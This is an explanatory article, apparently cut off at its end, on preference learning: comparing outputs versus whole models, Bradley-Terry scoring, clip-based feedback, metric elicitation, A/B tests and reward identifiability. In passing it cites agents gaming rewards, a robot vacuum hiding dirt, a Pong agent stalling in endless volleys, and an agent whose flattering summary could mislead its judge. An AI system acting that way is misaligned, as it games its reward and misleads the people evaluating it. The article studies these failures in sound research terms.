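# Comparing whole models and comparing single outputs in learning from human preferences

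## What is the difference between comparing two models and comparing two outputs?

Preference learning is the part of machine learning in which an algorithm infers what a person tends to prefer from many judgments about which of two things is better. In ordinary supervised learning, by contrast, someone supplies a correct answer or target number for every training example. Companies that build chatbots use preference learning to train them, and researchers use similar judgments to decide which chatbot is best.

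A person can compare two outputs, such as two answers to the same question, or two models, the systems that wrote the answers. Someone may prefer one model's answers most of the time and still, with good reason, want to keep the other model, so the two comparisons can give different results. Writers on the subject often treat comparing models as comparing outputs many times, which is sometimes harmless.

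### Models, outputs and judges

A *model* is a function that gives, for each input, a probability distribution over outputs. An *output*, or sample, is one draw from that distribution. With a chatbot, the input is a user's request and the output is a response. The same request can bring a different response the next time because each response is a new draw. A classifier that always returns the same label for the same input is also a model, with all of the probability on one output. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error how to act in an environment, the model is called a *policy*, and it gives probabilities over actions for each situation. Running the policy produces a *trajectory*, a record of situations and actions in order. A trajectory counts as one output, and so does a *segment*, a continuous stretch of a longer trajectory.

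A person can read or watch a single output in full, but nobody can observe everything a model might do, because that includes every possible response to every possible input. People therefore have to judge a model from partial evidence, such as a period of use, summary statistics, or a sample of its outputs.

The *judge* is the person who makes the comparison. Cao and Bayati (2024) point out in *A Probabilistic Approach for Model Alignment with Human Comparisons* that their mathematics applies unchanged if a large language model replaces the person. An automated judge may still choose differently from a person, so it has a separate name here, *LLM judge*.

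Judges make comparisons instead of giving scores mostly because people score inconsistently. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially when the AI's task was to control a simulated robot.

### From verdicts to scores

A *reward function* gives each output a number meant to reflect how good people find it. In classical reinforcement learning an engineer writes this function by hand, and it easily goes wrong. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns its reward once all the dirt is gone. The robot observes dirt only through a camera, so it may learn to cover the dirt up. The alternative is to learn the reward function from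 people's comparisons. (Many papers call the result a "reward model". The word "model" there does not mean the system whose behaviour is in question.)

Verdicts are not numbers, so something has to connect the two. Usually it is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which, despite its name, is an assumption about judges. Every item has a score, and the log-odds that the judge prefers one item to another equal the difference of their scores. For two outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r(y_1)$ and $r(y_2)$, that gives

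$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}$$

where the symbol $\succ$ means "preferred to". With equal scores the probability is 50%. A difference of 1 gives the better output a 73% chance of winning, a difference of 2 gives it 88%, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Only differences count: add ten to every score and no prediction changes. To learn a reward function, an algorithm runs the formula backwards and looks for the scores under which the judge's actual verdicts would have been most probable.

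Christiano and colleagues compare these scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings likewise estimates who will win. They also adjust the formula by assuming a 10% chance that the judge answers at random, which caps the better item's chance of winning at 95%. Without this adjustment, the formula implies that a judge almost never errs when the gap in scores is huge, but real people misclick and lose attention even on easy questions.

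Cao and Bayati explain the formula with a simple model of a judge, who perceives the worth of each option with some random error and picks whichever looks better at that moment. If the error follows a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the result is the curve above, but with the difference in worth divided by a number $\gamma$. This number is small for an expert, who picks the better option almost every time, and large for someone whose choices are close to coin tosses. A 73% preference can therefore come from a small difference in worth seen by a reliable judge or a large difference seen by an unreliable one, and we can't tell which from the verdicts alone.

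The formula is the same whether the items are chess players, responses or entire chatbots. This is convenient for statisticians, but it makes it easy to lose track of what people compared.

### What the judge compares and what the analyst infers

Comparisons differ both in what the judge compares and in what an analyst later concludes from her choices. The judge may compare outputs or models, the analyst may want to know which model is better or what the judge values, and all four combinations exist.

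| | To find out what the judge values | To find out which model is better |
|---|---|---|
| **The judge compares outputs** | Standard training from human feedback, which learns a reward function | Public chatbot leaderboards |
| **The judge compares models** | Metric elicitation | A trial of two assistants |

Standard training from human feedback belongs in the top left. Cao and Bayati describe the usual pipeline for language models, in which developers first train the model on example responses, then fit a reward function to people's comparisons, then adjust the model by reinforcement learning to earn more reward. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, merges the last two steps but relies on the same comparisons. The whole model does receive a grade at the end, but the algorithm computes it and no judge gives it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann,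 Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains that reinforcement learning aims for the policy with the highest *expected* return, which is the total reward of a trajectory averaged over everything the policy might do.

The leaderboards are in the top right. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) describes the simplest set-up, in which researchers draw a prompt from a fixed distribution, have models A and B each respond, ask a person which response she prefers, and discard ties. The quantity of interest is $p$, which the paper defines as the probability that a randomly sampled evaluator prefers B over A. This definition is worded as a preference between models, but each evaluator has seen only one response from each and may have no opinion about the models themselves. *Efficient and Reliable Benchmarking for Generative Models via K-wise Human Preferences* (2024) presents a variant in which each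 vote covers more than two outputs, and the same point applies. All these methods produce an *aggregated ranking*, an ordering of models computed from many verdicts on outputs.

Researchers in reinforcement learning made this step explicit years earlier. In one family of methods that Wirth and colleagues survey, policy 1 counts as better than policy 2 if its trajectories are preferred on average, and the algorithm estimates this from the share of comparisons that policy 1 wins. This is a chosen definition of "better", and others are possible.

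The top two cells are easy to confuse because in both, the judge sees two responses and clicks on one. To learn a reward function, one must keep the text of the responses, but it doesn't matter where they came from, and both may come from the same model. Ranking models requires keeping the models' names, and the text could be deleted. A reward function can also score new outputs that no judge has seen, whereas in the policy-ranking methods, as Wirth and colleagues note, each new pair of policies needs new comparisons.

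In the bottom row, the judge compares two models. For example, an office tries two assistants for two weeks each, and the staff say which they want to keep. Metric elicitation also belongs in this row. Koyejo explains in *Model-Based Preference Optimization* that the judge chooses between classifiers by their rates of different errors, which reveals how bad she thinks each error is.

Sometimes a question is worded as a comparison of models, but the answer is evidence about single outputs. In an example from Cao and Bayati, a manufacturer has two statistical models of what customers will pay for an electric car, and shows a manager their predictions for one configuration with a 300-mile range. Model A predicts $52,000 and model B predicts $41,000, and the manager is asked which is more plausible. Although the question is framed as a choice between models, she is choosing between two numbers,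 so Cao and Bayati call it a "sample-level comparison". They add that the same two models may be easy to tell apart on one input and nearly impossible to tell apart on another. They ask the question this way because models are hard to compare directly, whereas anyone who knows the trade can judge a price. From the answers they infer the coefficients that the pricing formula should have, which neither of the table's two columns covers.

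A *set comparison* falls between comparing two outputs and comparing two models. The judge sees two groups of outputs, each from one model, and gives a single verdict on the groups. She still sees only outputs, but she can notice features that no single output has. For example, ten short stories may each be good but all have the same plot. Features of a group, such as diversity and bias, are called *distributional properties*, and a judge who reads the stories one pair at a time has no reason to object to them. How close a set comparison comes to a judgment of the model depends on the size of the groups and how they were chosen.

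### Two assistants

Suppose a company has to choose between assistant A and assistant B, and tries both on a hundred typical requests. On ninety of them, A's response is a little clearer and better organised. On the other ten, A makes a serious mistake, such as recommending a dangerous dose of a medicine or deleting the wrong files, while B does the task correctly.

A judge of outputs compares the two models' responses one request at a time. She correctly prefers A's response on ninety requests and B's on ten. But she can record only "A" or "B", not how strong each preference is. Her ninety mild preferences for A and ten strong preferences for B therefore all count equally, and A ranks first.

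A judge of models has worked with both assistants long enough to know what each is like. When the company asks her which one to keep, she may well choose B because she remembers the files. She might instead choose A if the requests are for birthday rhymes and a bad rhyme does no harm. The choice depends on how the harm of a blunder compares with the benefit of a slightly clearer paragraph, which the count of ninety against ten doesn't measure.

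The judge of models can know less than the judge of outputs. If she sent each assistant only a few requests, she may never have seen A fail, and will recommend A without knowing the most important fact about it. The judge of outputs, who went through all hundred, saw the failures and marked them down. Her verdicts contain information that the other judge lacks, though simply counting them loses some of it.

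### How short clips became the standard

The question of what to show the judge is older than chatbots. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two groups of researchers independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. The field later sorted its comparisons into three types. Wirth and colleagues describe each type by what it requires of the judge, and *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same three types.

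An *action preference* compares two actions in the same situation, such as two moves in one chess position. These preferences are easy for an algorithm to learn from, since it need only take the preferred action in every situation, but they are hard to judge, because the judge must foresee where each action leads. A *state preference* compares two situations, and the judge must again estimate what will happen next. A *trajectory preference* compares two complete sequences of events, so the judge can see how each turned out. Learning from these is harder for the algorithm, which has to work out which of the many actions made the outcome better or worse.

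Formally, all three are comparisons of outputs, since an action in a situation is a trajectory one step long. But the shorter the output, the more the judge has to assume. To say that one move is better than another in the long run, she has to assume something about how the player will continue, which is an assumption about a policy. Wirth and colleagues mention one method that supplies the policy, so that the judge can look at samples of what would follow.

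Christiano and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, chose a length in between, and their design became the pattern for later work. A judge saw two video clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. She could prefer either clip, call them equal, or say she could not compare them, which removed the pair from the data. Three processes ran at the same time: the agent acted and learned to collect more of the estimated reward; the system picked pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour and sent them to the judge; and the system updated a neural network's reward estimate to fit the judge's answers, applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the total reward over each clip. The judge never compared two policies, only clips from one agent at various points in its training.

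With 700 comparisons from people, the agents nearly matched conventional reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robotics tasks, although they never saw the true reward. The results on Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed. The researchers also used 900 comparisons, in less than an hour, to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which no one had a reward function.

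Christiano and colleagues used short clips to make better use of the judges' time. Some earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times the human effort. Showing single frames would have required many more comparisons for the same result. The system learned more from a longer clip, but less per frame. People needed some time to understand even a very short clip, but beyond a certain length, viewing time grew roughly in proportion to the length of the clip. The researchers therefore chose the shortest clip for which that proportion held. This was a sensible use of the judges' time, but it isn't evidence that a two-second clip can show everything people care about in an agent's behaviour.

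The choice had drawbacks. On the game Qbert, the agent failed to get past the first level with human feedback, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Two clips also usually start from different situations, so a judge may prefer one only because the agent had a luckier start. Wirth and colleagues wrote in the same year that they knew of no algorithm that could handle this. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged the problem and claimed that their method overcame it, and their results suggest that the method can at least work despite it.

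When developers applied the method to language models, the judge compared whole responses to a prompt instead of clips. That removed some of the difficulty, since a response is usually complete in itself, but the judge still saw one pair at a time. A failure in the 2017 experiments suggests what she can miss. In a test with simulated verdicts, the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start of training. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it kept up the same volley indefinitely. Christiano and colleagues blame the early data, from which the reward function had captured only part of the goal. A human judge might also have had trouble noticing the fault, because a two-second clip of an endless rally can look just like a clip of a good one.

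## How can a person be asked to judge a whole model?

A person can judge a whole model through a stand-in for it, such as summary figures, a set of outputs that somebody chose, a period of use, or a live experiment on users. For example, an endless Pong rally looks like good play in a two-second clip, but a table of final scores would immediately reveal the problem. The person's verdict applies to the model only if seeing what the stand-in leaves out would not have changed it.

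### Summary figures

Figures can cover far more cases than anyone could read. A failure that happens once in a thousand requests shows up in them if somebody thought to count that kind of failure. But they leave out the individual cases, so a judge who reads "5% missed" can't tell whether the model missed hard cases or obvious ones.

A developer who trains a classifier needs a *performance metric*, a formula that turns the classifier's record of right and wrong decisions into one grade. The formula should reflect what the user cares about, but a doctor, for example, usually can't say how many false alarms equal one missed cancer. In *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2019) found a way to work out the formula from easier questions. In *metric elicitation*, the doctor only has to say which classifier in each pair she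 prefers, and an algorithm works out her formula from the answers.

In the simplest version, the model is a classifier that sorts cases into two classes, such as cancer and no cancer. A *confusion matrix* summarizes the classifier by the share of cases in each of four groups: true positives (cancers the classifier flags), false negatives (cancers it misses), false positives (healthy people it flags) and true negatives (healthy people it clears).

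Suppose 1,000 people take a screening test and 100 of them have cancer. The classifier estimates each person's probability of cancer and flags everyone above a threshold. These are invented results for four thresholds, from the strictest, A, to the most lenient, D:

| Version | Missed cancers | False alarms | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 | 93.0% |
| B | 5 | 200 | 79.5% |
| C | 3 | 240 | 75.7% |
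| D | 2 | 320 | 67.8% |

A has the highest accuracy. A doctor who prefers B to A accepts 150 more false alarms to catch 15 more cancers, so she considers one missed cancer worse than 10 false alarms. Next she compares B with D, which catches 3 more cancers but raises 120 more false alarms. She still prefers B, so she considers a missed cancer less bad than 40 false alarms. Finally she compares B with C, which adds 20 false alarms for each extra cancer caught, and chooses C. Her three choices show, without her having to name a number, that she considers a missed cancer as bad as somewhere between 20 and 40 false alarms.

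### Finding the weights

The algorithm does the same thing systematically. It assumes that the judge has a *linear* metric in her head, which means that every error of a given kind costs her the same:

$$\phi = (1-a)\,TP + a\,TN$$

Here $TP$ and $TN$ are the shares of true positives and true negatives among all cases, and $a$ is an unknown weight between 0 and 1. These two shares are enough to describe the whole matrix because the share of people with cancer is the same for every classifier, so $TP$ also determines the share of missed cancers and $TN$ the share of false alarms.

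The weight $a$ is also the judge's preferred threshold. If a person has cancer with probability $p$, flagging them has an average value of $(1-a)p$ and clearing them has an average value of $a(1-p)$, so flagging is better exactly when $p$ is greater than $a$. For the doctor above, $a$ lies between 1/41 and 1/21, so her ideal test flags anyone whose probability of cancer exceeds a threshold between 2.4% and 4.8%. The algorithm can learn her weights just by finding her preferred threshold.

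It may ask only about matrices that some classifier could really produce. Plotted with $TP$ on one axis and $TN$ on the other, these *feasible* matrices form a shape like a lens. At one tip is the classifier that flags everyone, and at the other the classifier that flags no one. The shape has no dents, because one can toss a coin between two classifiers and so reach any point on the line between them. It is symmetrical, because reversing all of a classifier's decisions gives the point directly opposite. A perfect classifier would normally lie outside the lens. The upper edge consists of the threshold classifiers, and as one moves along it the judge's score rises to a single peak and then falls. (This requires that the probabilities vary smoothly across cases, without many cases sharing exactly the same value.)

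A single peak makes binary search possible. The algorithm starts with thresholds of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the judge compares each with the next. If she prefers 0.25 to both 0 and 0.5, her peak must lie below 0.5, and the algorithm drops the upper half. If she prefers 0.5 to both 0.25 and 0.75, it keeps the middle half. It then divides the remaining range in the same way. Each round takes four comparisons, though Hiranandani (2021) noted in the doctoral thesis *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* that three are enough.

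Five rounds shrink the range to 1/32, or about 0.03, after 15 to 20 questions. Halving it again takes another three or four questions. In general, the number of questions grows as $\log(1/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the width at which the search stops. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate.

They also allow for wrong answers. The judge may answer wrongly whenever the two matrices differ by less than $\epsilon_\Omega$ on her own metric, but she must answer correctly when they differ by more. The error in each recovered weight is then at most

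$$\sqrt{2}\,\epsilon + \frac{2}{k_0}\sqrt{2k_1\,\epsilon_\Omega}$$

where $k_0$ and $k_1$ describe how densely the cases crowd around the best threshold. (The 2019 paper scales the weights slightly differently, and measures $\epsilon$ as an angle.) More questions shrink the first term but not the second. The square root in the second term comes from the shape of the peak. The curve is nearly flat at the top, so thresholds that lie some way apart can have almost the same score. A judge who is a hundred times more discerning improves that term only tenfold.

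This assumption allows for mistakes on close calls but not on easy questions. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the careless slips that Christiano and colleagues allowed for, and such a slip in the first round of a binary search can discard the half that contains the right answer.

Some common metrics are ratios instead of weighted sums. One is the F-measure, which ignores true negatives and is popular when positive cases are rare. For ratio metrics, the algorithm searches for the judge's favourite and least favourite classifiers, then looks for the one formula that fits both results.

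### Ten people and a cancer test

The 2019 experiments used simulated judges, programs that answered according to weights the researchers had chosen. On artificial data, the search recovered linear weights to within about 0.01. *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) then reported the first trial with real people, which Hiranandani's thesis describes in more detail.

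The first difficulty was that people misread confusion matrices. The thesis cites research by Hong Shen and colleagues, who interviewed 7 people and surveyed 102, and found that the terms and the layout, including the reading direction, confused lay readers. In a further study with 483 people, a flow chart was the most popular alternative, followed by a bar chart. Ali and colleagues therefore showed both charts for each classifier, with all numbers out of 100 patients, and put a button reading "I prefer this one" under each pair.

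The data came from 699 breast tumours, about 35% of them malignant. The researchers fitted a standard statistical model to half of the cases and used the other half to calculate matrices for different thresholds. Ten highly educated people aged 25 to 28 took part, half of whom knew nothing about machine learning. Each went through the binary search and then, without being told that anything had changed, compared fifteen more pairs drawn at random.

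All ten people gave more weight to catching cancer than to sparing healthy people a false alarm, but the ratio ranged from below 2 to about 31. Six people's weights imply that a missed cancer is about six or seven times as bad as a false alarm. On the fifteen extra pairs, the weights predicted every choice for three people, at least 87% of choices for six others, and 73% for the tenth.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because the researchers drew the fifteen pairs from a circle in the middle of the feasible set, where almost any sensible metric gives the same winner for most pairs. For someone with weights of 0.875 and 0.125, always choosing the classifier with fewer missed cancers would match her weights on about 95% of pairs drawn this way, and choosing by plain accuracy would match on about 80%. Most participants said afterwards that they had gone for fewer missed cancers.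 Ali and colleagues acknowledge that without a baseline they can't say how effective the method is. A harder test would have used pairs close to each person's own exchange rate, where a small error in the weights changes the answer.

The interviews are better evidence for the approach. Everyone knew which error was worse, but nobody could say with full confidence how much worse, and they agreed that comparing two charts was easier than naming a figure. They also asked for information the charts left out. Some wanted to know the stage of the cancers, because they would have chosen differently for a missed early tumour than for a missed late one. Others wanted to know how much a false alarm would cost a patient and how much distress it would cause. Each person presumably filled these gaps with her own guesses, so part of the spread in the weights may reflect different guesses about the facts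 rather than different values.

### Adding fairness between groups

A test with a good overall record can still miss far more cancers in women than in men. Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, extended the method so that the judge's answers also reveal how much she minds such gaps. For two classes and two groups of people, the formula gives a cost, so lower is better:

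$$(1-\lambda)\,(a_1 r_1 + a_2 r_2) + \lambda\,(b_1 g_1 + b_2 g_2)$$

Here $r_1$ is the share of sick people whom the classifier misses, and $r_2$ is the share of healthy people whom it flags. The gaps $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the absolute differences between the two groups in each of these rates. The $a$ weights set how much each error rate counts, the $b$ weights set how much each gap counts, and $\lambda$ sets how much fairness matters compared with overall performance.

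The gaps make the search harder because the formula is no longer linear and bends wherever a gap changes direction. The algorithm therefore works in stages. First it offers classifiers with identical error rates in all groups, so that every gap is zero and the answers depend only on the $a$ weights. Then, to find the $b$ weights, it varies the gaps within regions where the formula has no bends. It finds $\lambda$ last. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to judges for whom a gap of 10 points is four times as bad as a gap of 5, instead of twice as bad.

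In both papers, the number of questions grows only linearly with the number of unknown weights, but the number of weights grows quickly as groups are added. Five groups form ten pairs, and with two gaps per pair that makes 20 weights for fairness alone. If each weight took around 15 questions, one judge would face 300 questions, each requiring her to take in ten error rates per classifier. The 2022 paper tested its method on simulated judges, and the ten people in the cancer trial saw no groups. It is not known whether a person could answer such questions consistently.

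### A chosen set of outputs

Summarising a model with figures such as error rates requires someone to define what counts as an error, which is easy when the model detects tumours but hard when it writes short stories. The judge can instead look at actual outputs and form an impression, but someone has to choose those outputs, and the choice can determine her verdict.

Random draws are the fairest choice, but they tend to miss rare faults. If a model makes a serious mistake on one request in ten, a judge who sees ten random outputs has a 35% chance of seeing no mistake at all. If it makes one on one request in a hundred, that chance rises to 90%. She is then likely to prefer whichever model has the nicer ordinary answers, because she has seen nothing else.

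Showing a judge only the cases where two models differ saves time, since identical answers can't help her choose between them. But it makes the difference look bigger than it is. Suppose the models give the same answer to 95% of requests, and model B is usually better on the rest. A judge who sees only the disagreements will conclude that B is far superior, although a user would see a difference in only about one request in twenty. She may be right to prefer B but wrong to think it worth a higher price. She also learns nothing about the faults the models share.

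The worst cases are useful to a judge who cares more about disasters than averages, such as a hospital choosing between two programs for drug doses. They don't show how often the disasters happen. They can also mislead if the testers searched one model harder than the other, because the worst of 10,000 outputs will usually look worse than the worst of 100, even from the same model. Whoever picks the worst cases must also be able to recognise a bad output. If an LLM judge picks them, the person won't see the mistakes that the LLM can't recognise.

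A judge can allow for much of this if she knows how the outputs were chosen and how common each kind of output is. For example, if a failure is shown with the note "This happens once in 200 requests", she can see both what the failure looks like and how often it occurs.

Interface designers often choose outputs for purposes other than judging a whole model. Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, argues that outputs should be chosen mainly to maximise the information gained from the judge's answer. That makes sense for training a reward function, but it is a poor rule for judging a model, because the most informative outputs are often borderline or unusual.

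Shi also describes interactive groupwise comparison, a tool that shows many outputs at once. It collects recordings of a simulated agent's behaviour, sorts them by similarity, and displays them as a circular tree. The judge can click on any branch to see its recordings, follow lines that suggest useful comparisons, and set two groups side by side to choose the better one. This comes close to a set comparison, but each group holds similar behaviours rather than a fair sample of one model's behaviour, so the judge is comparing behaviours, such as two ways of walking, rather than models. The system then draws pairs of recordings from the two groups and treats each pair as if she had compared it. This will sometimes be wrong, since the worst recording in the preferred group may be worse than the best one in the other.

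One can also condense outputs instead of selecting them. Shi suggests that language models could summarise long outputs and mark possible problems for the judge. That would help with outputs such as computer code, which takes a long time to read and run. But the judge would then be comparing two summaries, and could prefer a clumsy agent because its summary made it sound competent.

### A period of use

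Someone who works with an assistant for two weeks sees how it handles her own requests. She also notices things that don't appear in single outputs, such as whether it repeats itself or whether its mistakes are easy to spot.

Two weeks is still a small sample. At 20 requests a day, ten working days make 200 requests, and a fault that occurs once in 500 requests has a 67% chance of never showing up. Her requests also differ from other people's, so an accountant and a novelist who try the same two assistants may disagree completely even if both judge well.

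The requests a judge makes also depend on the model. People quickly stop asking an assistant for things it does badly, and they learn to phrase questions in the way that works. By the second week, the judge may be sending assistant A only the requests that suit it. If she then tries assistant B, she brings habits formed with A and may rate B lower as a result. Trying the assistants in random order, or having half the staff start with each, reduces this problem for the group, though not for any one person.

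After using a model for a while, a person remembers an overall impression of it. Like summary figures, this impression combines many outputs, but nobody knows how the person weighs them. A single deleted file may outweigh a hundred good paragraphs, either because the deletion was that serious or because it was recent.

### Experiments on users

A company with many users can compare two models without asking anyone for an opinion. In an *A/B test*, it randomly assigns users to model A or model B and compares what the two groups do, for example how often they click or come back. Companies often use A/B tests to decide whether to launch a product.

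Hiranandani and colleagues suggested in 2019 that an A/B test could supply the answers in metric elicitation. They point out that each person sees outputs from only one classifier, but the user population as a whole acts as the judge. This stretches the meaning of "judge", because no user compares the models and most don't know that there is a second one. Whoever chose what to measure decided what counts as better. If the company measures engagement, as Hiranandani and colleagues propose in the 2022 paper, it learns which model people use more. People may use a model more because it is better, or because its first answer is so unclear that they have to ask again.

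Still, an A/B test has an advantage over the other stand-ins because users work with the whole model on real requests under real conditions. It also detects effects that no judge would report, such as users quietly giving up.

Its main weakness is that people differ so much. One user clicks on ten results a day and another on one, whichever model they have. This variation makes a small difference between the models hard to detect. Search engines can reduce the problem by *interleaving*, which mixes the results of two search functions into one list. In a common version, the functions take turns adding their highest-ranked remaining result, and the one that goes first is chosen at random. The user sees an ordinary page of results. Every click counts as a vote for the function that supplied the result, so a person who clicks a lot adds votes to both sides, and the effect of her general habits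 largely cancels out.

*How does clickthrough data reflect retrieval quality?* (Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims, 2008) compared the approaches on a search engine for scientific papers. The interleaved tests were substantially more accurate and more sensitive than usage measures recorded separately for each search function. Their main explanation, given in the blog post *Testing rankers by interleaving search results* (2008), is that a searcher who sees both sets of results has the easier task of expressing a relative preference. *Large Scale Validation and Analysis of Interleaved Search Evaluation* (Chapelle, Joachims and colleagues, 2012) added data from two major commercial search engines, because until then only isolated studies had checked how well interleaving agreed with other methods.

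Interleaving gains this sensitivity by measuring something narrower than which search function is better overall. Each click is a preference between results for one query, and the final score is a ranking aggregated from those preferences. The user never sees either function's own list. Suppose function A returns ten nearly identical pages. That list would annoy anyone who wanted a choice, but in the mixed list function B supplies the variety, and A's results may get plenty of clicks. An A/B test might catch this. A list of links is also easy to mix, but there is no obvious way to mix two paragraphs of advice, so a chatbot company that wants the same user to compare two models usually has to show her both answers.

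### What a verdict costs

Few studies have measured how long people take to judge a whole model. The researchers in the cancer trial didn't time the answers, though Hiranandani noticed that people took longer when the two matrices were close, and recommended recording response times in future. The slower answers fit the assumption that errors happen mostly on close pairs, but nobody checked whether they were less accurate.

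Metric elicitation needs few answers from people, but it only has to find one number, whereas a reward function has to score every possible behaviour. The cancer search needed at most 20 answers per person, while Christiano and colleagues used 700 comparisons of clips to train agents on simulated robotics tasks. Much of the work in metric elicitation also comes before anyone is asked to compare models. In the cancer example, someone had to find out which of the 699 tumours were malignant before anybody could draw a confusion matrix. Most of what people ask a chatbot has no correct label to look up, so a team would first have to define the kinds of error it cares about and then count them.

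Reliability is even harder to measure. Researchers often check whether different judges agree about outputs and treat disagreement as a sign of error, but two careful people may disagree about models because they want different things. The two participants whose weights differed most treated a missed cancer as being as bad as about 2 and about 31 false alarms, respectively. By those weights, they would still agree on roughly 85% of pairs like the random ones in the trial, but they would always disagree about A and B in the screening example, where the trade-off is 10 false alarms per cancer. The agreement rate therefore depends heavily on which models the judges see, and it can't separate differences in values from mistakes. Repeating the search with the same person some weeks later would help to do that, but each of the ten people in the trial had only one session.

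## What do comparisons of outputs reveal?

Comparisons of outputs can reveal how much better a judge finds one output than another, but only if her mistakes follow a known pattern. Otherwise, even unlimited comparisons of the same kind, which would remove chance error from the estimates, would leave the size of her preference unknown.

### One input, several outputs

Suppose a chatbot writes three responses to one request, and a judge compares each pair many times. She prefers response A to B 73% of the time, and B to C 90% of the time. Turned around, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the difference in reward from the probability $P$ that she prefers the first response of a pair:

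$$r(y_1) - r(y_2) = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

A is therefore 1.0 above B, and B is 2.2 above C. That puts A 3.2 above C, so she should prefer A to C 96% of the time. If she does so only 80% of the time, the formula doesn't describe her. (A group of judges with different values can also break the formula, even if each of them follows it.)

Only differences between rewards affect the comparisons, so rewards of 3.2, 2.2 and 0 could equally be 103.2, 102.2 and 100. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) state in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* that Bradley-Terry comparisons, if varied enough, identify a reward up to translation, meaning up to an added constant. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) fix the constant by convention, requiring the parameters of the reward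 function to sum to zero.

With many requests there is a separate unknown constant for each, because the judge only ever compares responses to the same request. Call the constant for request $x$ $c(x)$, and let $\bar r_A(x)$ and $\bar r_B(x)$ be the average rewards of two models' responses to it. If both models answer the same requests, the difference between them is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\bar r_A(x) + c(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_x\big[\bar r_B(x) + c(x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\bar r_A(x) - \bar r_B(x)\big]$$

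and the constants cancel. They do no harm in training either, since a model chooses its response but not the request.

Each score includes an arbitrary constant that depends on the request, so the constants don't cancel if model A answered lawyers' requests and model B answered students'. They also prevent a developer from finding out which requests a model handles badly. If its answer to a tax question scores 5 and its poem scores 2, the tax answer isn't necessarily better. It is easy to compare such scores by mistake, because a fitted reward function still returns a number for every response to every request. In the set-up of Zhu and colleagues, the reward is a weighted sum of features of the request and the response, and the data contain only differences between two responses' features. A feature of the request alone, such as its length, drops out of every difference, so the comparisons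 put no limit on its weight.

Zhu and colleagues note that a judge could also compare responses to different requests, and that their results extend easily to that case. These comparisons would fix the constants relative to one another. But asking a person whether a tax answer is better than a poem is stranger than asking which of two tax answers is better.

### Comparing trajectories

When the output is a trajectory, the reward function usually gives a number to each step. Algorithms assume that the judge compares trajectories by their return, the sum of these numbers, in which later rewards may count for less. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out which changes to a reward function leave every such comparison unchanged.

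One of these changes is *potential shaping*. For example, suppose a robot starts in the kitchen and has to reach the garden through the hall. One reward function gives 10 points for reaching the garden. Another gives 4 points for entering the hall from the kitchen, subtracts 4 if the robot returns to the kitchen, and gives 6 for entering the garden from the hall. Without discounting, every trip that ends in the garden earns a total of 10 points under both.

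In general, shaping assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each situation $s$ and changes the reward for a step from $s$ to $s'$ by $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\gamma$ here is the discount per step. In the example, $\Phi$ is 4 in the hall and 0 elsewhere. Over a complete trajectory, the middle terms cancel and the return falls by $\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the trajectory began. This is like the constant for each request, with the starting situation in place of the request. Skalse and colleagues also let the judge compare trajectories from different starts, so in their results the comparisons reveal shaping unless it changes the returns from all starts by the same amount.

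Shaping never changes which policy is best, but it can mislead someone who reads the reward function to learn what the judge values. The second function above, for example, makes it look as if she likes halls.

Skalse and colleagues' main results on trajectories cover two kinds of judge. A *noisy* judge makes mistakes with the probability given by the Bradley-Terry formula, and an *error-free* judge always chooses the option with the higher return. Both kinds may compare complete trajectories or fragments of any length.

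| Judge and material | Changes to the reward function that no comparison can detect |
|---|---|
| Noisy, fragments | Only changes to rewards for impossible steps |
| Noisy, complete trajectories | Shaping that moves all starts equally; changes to rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
| Error-free, fragments | Multiplying all rewards by a positive number; changes to rewards for impossible steps; in some environments, any change that keeps single-step rewards in order and leaves zero at zero |
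| Error-free, complete trajectories | Shaping that moves all starts equally; multiplying all rewards by a positive number; changes to rewards for unreachable steps; possibly others |

Noisy comparisons of fragments reveal so much because a fragment can be a single step or empty. An empty fragment has a return of zero, so if the judge's noise level is known, the log-odds of preferring a step to an empty fragment give the reward for that step. If the noise level is unknown, the rewards can be determined only up to a positive scale factor, which does not affect which policy is best.

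How much an error-free judge's comparisons of fragments reveal depends on the environment. If she prefers two steps of one kind to a single step of another, then, ignoring discounting, the single step is worth less than twice as much as each of the two. If the environment allows no such combinations, her comparisons reveal only how the steps rank.

### How mistakes carry information

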